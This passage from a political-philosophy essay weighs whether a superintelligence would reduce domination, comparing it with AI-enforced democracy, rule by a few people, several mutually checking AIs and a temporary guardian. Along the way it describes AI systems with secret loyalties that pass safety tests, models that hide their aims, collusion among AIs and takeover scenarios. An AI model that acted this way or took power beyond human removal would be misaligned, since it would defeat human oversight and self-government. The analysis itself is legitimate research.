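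Her account has less certain implications for the machine's own power. Unlike the lone mugger's power, it would last, and no passer-by could stop it. But Gädeke's dominators get their power from social norms and positions that many people keep in place. A superintelligence that needed nobody's cooperation would need no such position, and it could keep its power even if every norm among humans changed.

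If domination requires some people to be empowered at the expense of others, subjection to a superintelligence might not count as domination, because all humans would be equally powerless. Kolodny also points out that Gädeke does not count someone as dominated merely because norms beyond their control constrain them. But Gädeke objects to norms that define a woman's status while giving her no chance to shape or interpret them. Under an unchecked superintelligence, everyone would be in that woman's position, because the machine would have the final say over the rules and what they meant.

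The second reading fits her theory better. She cares about structure because it can deny people the status of free and equal persons with a voice in the norms they live under. People who lack that voice don't gain it when everyone else loses it too. A structural republican should therefore say that the superintelligence had replaced the hierarchy among humans with one that puts all of them below the machine.

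## Which alternatives the gain must be measured against

Even if a superintelligence would leave less domination than there is now, someone who promotes non-domination couldn't conclude that people should welcome it, because another arrangement might leave even less. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, one partly checked superintelligence lowered total domination from 250 to 200. If new employment and family laws could have lowered it to 150, the superintelligence would be the wrong choice.

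The present may also be the wrong baseline. If AI is about to change who has power over whom, rejecting the superintelligence won't by itself preserve today's total of 250. People have to compare the superintelligence with whatever they would get instead, which could be better or much worse than the present.

| Arrangement | Private domination | Public domination |
|---|---|---|
| Today's states | Widespread | Limited where democracy works |
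| A democratic state that uses AI to enforce its laws | Much lower | Higher, unless citizens gain more control |
| A superintelligence that obeys a few humans | Whatever the few allow | Nearly total |
| Several AI systems that check one another | Lower, if they protect individuals | Depends on who controls them and whether they combine |
| An unchecked benevolent superintelligence | Very little | Total |
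| The same superintelligence, for a limited time | Very little while it rules | Total until it gives up its power |

### Whether today's states can stay as they are

AI is already adding to private power. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), which examines human rights in the European Union, describes employers who use AI to watch workers, intensify their work and make decisions without them. Smaller firms and even governments find it hard to stop depending on a few suppliers. European law already contains some remedies, such as rules on data protection and platform work, so today's states could do more for Ana than they do.

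A bigger worry is that citizens may lose their hold over the state. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments stay responsive partly because of elections and partly because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army, and those people can refuse. If AI did this work, a government would lose much less by ignoring its citizens, even if every AI system did exactly what its operators asked. La Boétie's remedy for despotism, which was to stop cooperating, would then fail against human rulers too.

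Their evidence is mostly historical. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. In South Korea and Taiwan, by contrast, autocratic governments had to invest in education and the rule of law, which helped produce democracies about two generations later. These cases make the mechanism plausible but don't show how strong it is. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. No state has yet managed without its people's labour, so nobody has seen what an established democracy would do in that position.

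Kulveit and colleagues also warn that remedies can backfire. If the state taxed AI companies to pay Ana a basic income, she would depend on the state, which would no longer need her taxes.

### A democratic state that enforces its laws with AI

A democratic state could do much of what the superintelligence would do without abolishing elections or courts. AI that read every rota and payroll might catch nearly all the employers who punish complaints. In the example, suppose this cut the average private master's score from 0.5 to 0.1, so that private domination fell from 150 to 30. The state's own score could then more than double, from 0.1 to almost 0.22 per person, before the total rose above 250. (By the threshold of 0.15 used earlier, though, nobody would count as a free person in a state that scored 0.22.)

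Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, give reasons to expect some increase in domination. They draw on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who think free societies occupy a narrow corridor between a state too strong for people to control and a state too weak to govern. AI makes surveillance cheap for governments, which could make the state too strong and increase public domination. It also helps private groups hide from governments or overwhelm them, which could make the state too weak and increase private domination.

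Bullock and colleagues fear that if AI made enforcement perfect, laws that are tolerable today would become oppressive. They draw on history and on present-day examples. In 2022, for instance, American regulators had Tesla recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs, a behavior it had learned from human drivers. The police usually overlook this when people do it at empty junctions.

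A republican might partly welcome perfect enforcement. When nearly everyone breaks a law and the police choose whom to fine, each officer has the power to discriminate, and a system that treated everyone alike would remove it. But whoever writes the rules would gain power, because people could no longer count on anyone to ignore violations of a bad rule. Citizens would need more control over their legislators than they have now.

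Administrative law offers a partial model. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, notes that government agencies often know more than the legislatures that create them and the courts that oversee them, and may drift from their original goals. The law therefore has rules about what legislatures may delegate and what procedures agencies must follow. Similar rules could require the payroll system to give Ana reasons and let her appeal to a human judge. *Liberty by Design* adds that new laws won't be enough to control an executive with superintelligent AI unless the executive's overseers also have AI.

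Even good rules could erode. Rost describes how a legislature might sensibly give an AI system one job after another because it did the previous ones well. In a crisis, the system might act beyond its mandate and get approval afterwards. Voters could approve of every step and still end up with little control. Officials might also speed this up deliberately. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that people in power can already weaken the public's control over them, for example by restricting free speech, and that better access to AI would make this easier.

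### A superintelligence that obeys a few people

If a small group controlled a superintelligence, everyone else would be at that group's mercy. Private domination would end only if the group wanted it to, and the group might let Ana's manager keep power over her if the manager were a friend.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. The head of an AI company could build systems with secret loyalties. These systems would pass safety tests and build the same loyalties into the next generation of systems they help to design. Or a few people could keep the most powerful AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup, design weapons or hack into military robots.

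Some of the evidence is historical, such as coups that succeeded with only a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene. Researchers have also trained AI systems that hide their aims until they get a chance to act on them. The rest is projection, since Forethought's report concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as military planning and hacking. Forethought also thinks countermeasures could reduce the risk to very low levels. Its recommendations include that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that armies buy from several suppliers, and that nobody be able to direct enough military AI to seize power alone.

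A group could also gain this kind of power without a coup. Forethought's exploratory note *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, which matches humans at almost every kind of thinking) might become a world government in practice if its AI then improved itself quickly enough, whatever its founders had intended. The note therefore favours a project run by a coalition of democracies over one run by a company or a single government. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) takes a more pessimistic view of a single government's project, and gives reasons to doubt that liberal democracy would survive even if the United States won a race to superintelligence.

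Rule by a few people is an awkward case for the measure that counts power in full. Suppose five of the 1,000 people control the superintelligence, end all private domination and don't dominate one another. The other 995 each score 1, for a total of 995. The total is 1,000 under the unchecked benevolent superintelligence. Rule by the five therefore comes out slightly better on this measure, however cruel they are, because the five themselves are free. Anyone who thinks the benevolent machine would be better has to give some weight to how rulers are likely to use their power, or to the insult of having human superiors.

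### Several AI systems that check one another

One alternative is to divide power among several AI systems, which applies the traditional republican remedy for a ruler with too much power. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes a scheme of this sort, in which people, states, companies and AI systems limit one another. It includes competing AI developers, expiry dates on the authority of AI systems, independent bodies that can demand evidence, and publicly owned AI so that citizens and governments don't depend entirely on companies.

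Other schemes would balance states against each other. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers devices that could enforce agreements on the computers that run AI. For example, each bloc of countries might be able to disable much of the others' AI hardware. This could stop one bloc from conquering another, but Ana would still be in the power of whoever controlled the AI in her own country.

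Republicans have an older reason to doubt that AI systems could protect people by threatening one another. *Resisting the Global Leviathan* (Linger, 2017) distinguishes reciprocal power, where each party can hit back, from constitutional provision, where an authority takes away everyone's power to interfere. In *Republicanism*, Pettit rejected reciprocal power as a way to protect individuals because it would lead to a war of all against all. Yet in 2010 he suggested that weaker states could form blocs to counterbalance stronger ones. Linger finds this inconsistent and argues for a democratic authority above the states. AI systems that merely threatened one another would have the same weakness as blocs of states, and people might get hurt when the systems carried out their threats.

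A more ambitious version would have several superintelligences that belonged to nobody. Suppose there are three, any two of them can stop the third, and each has a 1 percent chance a year of turning against people. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two turn in the same year is about 0.03 percent, or one in 3,400. That is far below one in 450, the threshold for a single superintelligence in the earlier calculation about permanent failure. But if all three have the same hidden flaw, the chance is still 1 percent. A shared flaw is a realistic worry because a few companies dominate the market. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supplied 88 percent of the language model services that businesses used through APIs.

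The three might also combine on purpose. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) recommended that AIs jointly restrain any selfish AI among them, but listed collusion and concentrated power among the risks. Lovett and Pettit's neighbours in the park would struggle to find out that they both wanted to attack the jogger, whereas superintelligences might discover a shared aim in a second. Some writers have imagined AIs cooperating by reading each other's code, though a commenter on *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, a LessWrong post, doubts this because current AI systems can't interpret even their own workings.

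If the three systems never combined, Ana would be much safer than under one superintelligence, but she still wouldn't control any of them. The best version would let citizens dismiss any one system and rely on the others to enforce the decision. Citizens would then have a real share of control, but only while enough of the systems remained willing to carry out the citizens' decisions.

### A guardian that hands power back

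In *On the People's Terms*, Pettit asks why people should accept a regime that denies them freedom when an alternative exists. Anyone who wanted to install an unchecked superintelligence in a working democracy would find this question hard to answer. It would be easier to answer in a country where the only alternative is a dictator. Pettit also allows that an illegitimate regime may be worth tolerating if it could become legitimate.

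By Pettit's standard of shared control, a superintelligence would be illegitimate for as long as nobody could remove it. People might gain control of it, but only if it let them become capable enough or gave them a way to shut it down. The autocrats of South Korea and Taiwan needed educated workers, who could then press for change, but a superintelligence that needed nobody would not face that pressure. If an illegitimate regime is tolerable only when its people can reform it, this one is not tolerable. A superintelligence that meant to give up power might be tolerable, though, if a regime only has to be likely to reform itself.

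According to the LessWrong page *Nanny AI*, Goertzel's AI Nanny could be temporary in this sense, ruling for a fixed time or until it had met certain conditions. Forethought likewise wants any AGI project that might become a world government to start with an interim arrangement that its members must renegotiate after some years. But that limit would bind the people who run the project. If a superintelligence promised to give up power and nobody could overrule it, nobody could enforce the promise.

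*Rost* compares this with the Roman dictator, whom the Senate could appoint in an emergency for up to six months. Cincinnatus took the office in 458 BC, ended a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned at once. But he lived among people who expected him to step down and could have punished him if he hadn't.

Even a short guardianship adds a lot of domination if power counts in full. Suppose a superintelligence with a domination score of 1 rules for ten years, then gives way to a state that scores 0.1 and has no private domination under it. The present average is 0.25 per person. Total domination would match that of a continued present 60 years after the guardianship began, and there would be a gain only after that. If the superintelligence might never step down, the chance that it hands over on time must be more than about 93 percent for there to be an expected gain over 100 years.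 A republican can accept this use of probability because it concerns how long the power will exist, not how the guardian will use it.

A gradual handover of power wouldn't reduce the superintelligence's domination by much. The superintelligence could give people the courts in the first year, the police in the second and the power stations in the third, but as long as it could take them all back, it would still have power over everything people controlled. Its domination would end only when it lost the ability to retake control.

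People would also have to be able to govern themselves by then. A commenter on *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* warns that institutions can formally survive while losing the competence to take over again. Judges who have approved a superintelligence's rulings for decades may not know how to decide a hard case alone. Something would also have to keep Karl and Ana's manager from regaining their power. Joint leases, secure incomes and honest courts might prevent that, but a democratic state could introduce those without a guardian. A temporary guardian therefore has most to offer people who have no democratic state, or whose state can't protect them.

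### If every alternative has human masters

The best case for the net-gain claim compares the superintelligence with its feasible alternatives rather than with today's states. Someone will build extremely powerful AI, and either some humans will control it or none will. If humans control it, they won't need other people's taxes, labour or obedience, so nobody will be able to restrain them. Democracies will reach this point slowly, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, or suddenly, through a coup. Rival AI systems will only give each group of rulers its own territory. So in every feasible alternative, some humans will use AI to dominate others. If people will have a master they can't remove either way, they should prefer a benevolent machine that treats them all alike.

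If this is right, the machine's total no longer has to be below 250. Under the earlier compromise, where unused power counts for a fraction *a* of its full weight, a 1 percent annual chance of misuse gave the machine a total of 10 + 990*a*. If the five human rulers have a 10 percent chance and also end private domination, their total is 99.5 + 895.5*a*. That is higher, and so worse, than the machine's unless *a* is above about 0.95. The machine was better than the present only if *a* was below about 0.057. So even a republican who thinks a kindly master's power is nine-tenths as bad as a cruel master's should prefer the machine to the five rulers. Kolodny's theory also favors the machine over the five rulers, because the machine might spare people from having human superiors.

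But the argument depends on a forecast that all the other arrangements will fail, and the evidence for that forecast is fairly weak. Carvalho (2025), who describes how AGI might concentrate the economy and break democratic institutions, treats this as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power alone does not show that disempowerment would be permanent, and that a forecast must also explain why the available means of correction would fail. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that technical progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. Mass unemployment or political unrest might well interrupt that progress.

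It is also unclear whether a few people could keep the best AI to themselves. *Mythos and AI enabled coups*, a 2026 forum post about an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, predicts that rival companies and eventually open models will catch up. It describes this as only partly reassuring, because smaller groups could then cause serious disruption.

Suppose that without the machine, people will either keep something like today's democracy or fall under the five rulers. If unused power counts for half its full weight, the machine is the better choice only if the chance of falling under the rulers is above 89 percent. If unused power counts for a fifth, that threshold is 62 percent. If the rulers were crueller, with a 50 percent chance each year of abusing their power, the first threshold would fall to 59 percent. These figures leave out the risk that the machine fails permanently,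 and they assume that democracies don't use AI to protect people like Ana and Ines. Accounting for either possibility would raise the thresholds.

The argument also makes optimistic assumptions about the superintelligence without applying them to the alternatives. It assumes that engineers can make a superintelligence reliably benevolent. Engineers who could do that could probably also build AI systems that obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, which would make the democratic arrangements safer too. The argument also assumes that the people who build the superintelligence would give up the power they had, for a time, to make it serve only them. If some people with powerful AI would choose not to dominate everyone else, they could share control of it instead.

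A defender might answer that good builders can't vouch for their successors, so only a ruler that nobody can remove will keep AI out of worse hands. That may be true, but it is another forecast, and if people install such a ruler and the forecast is wrong, they won't be able to undo the choice.
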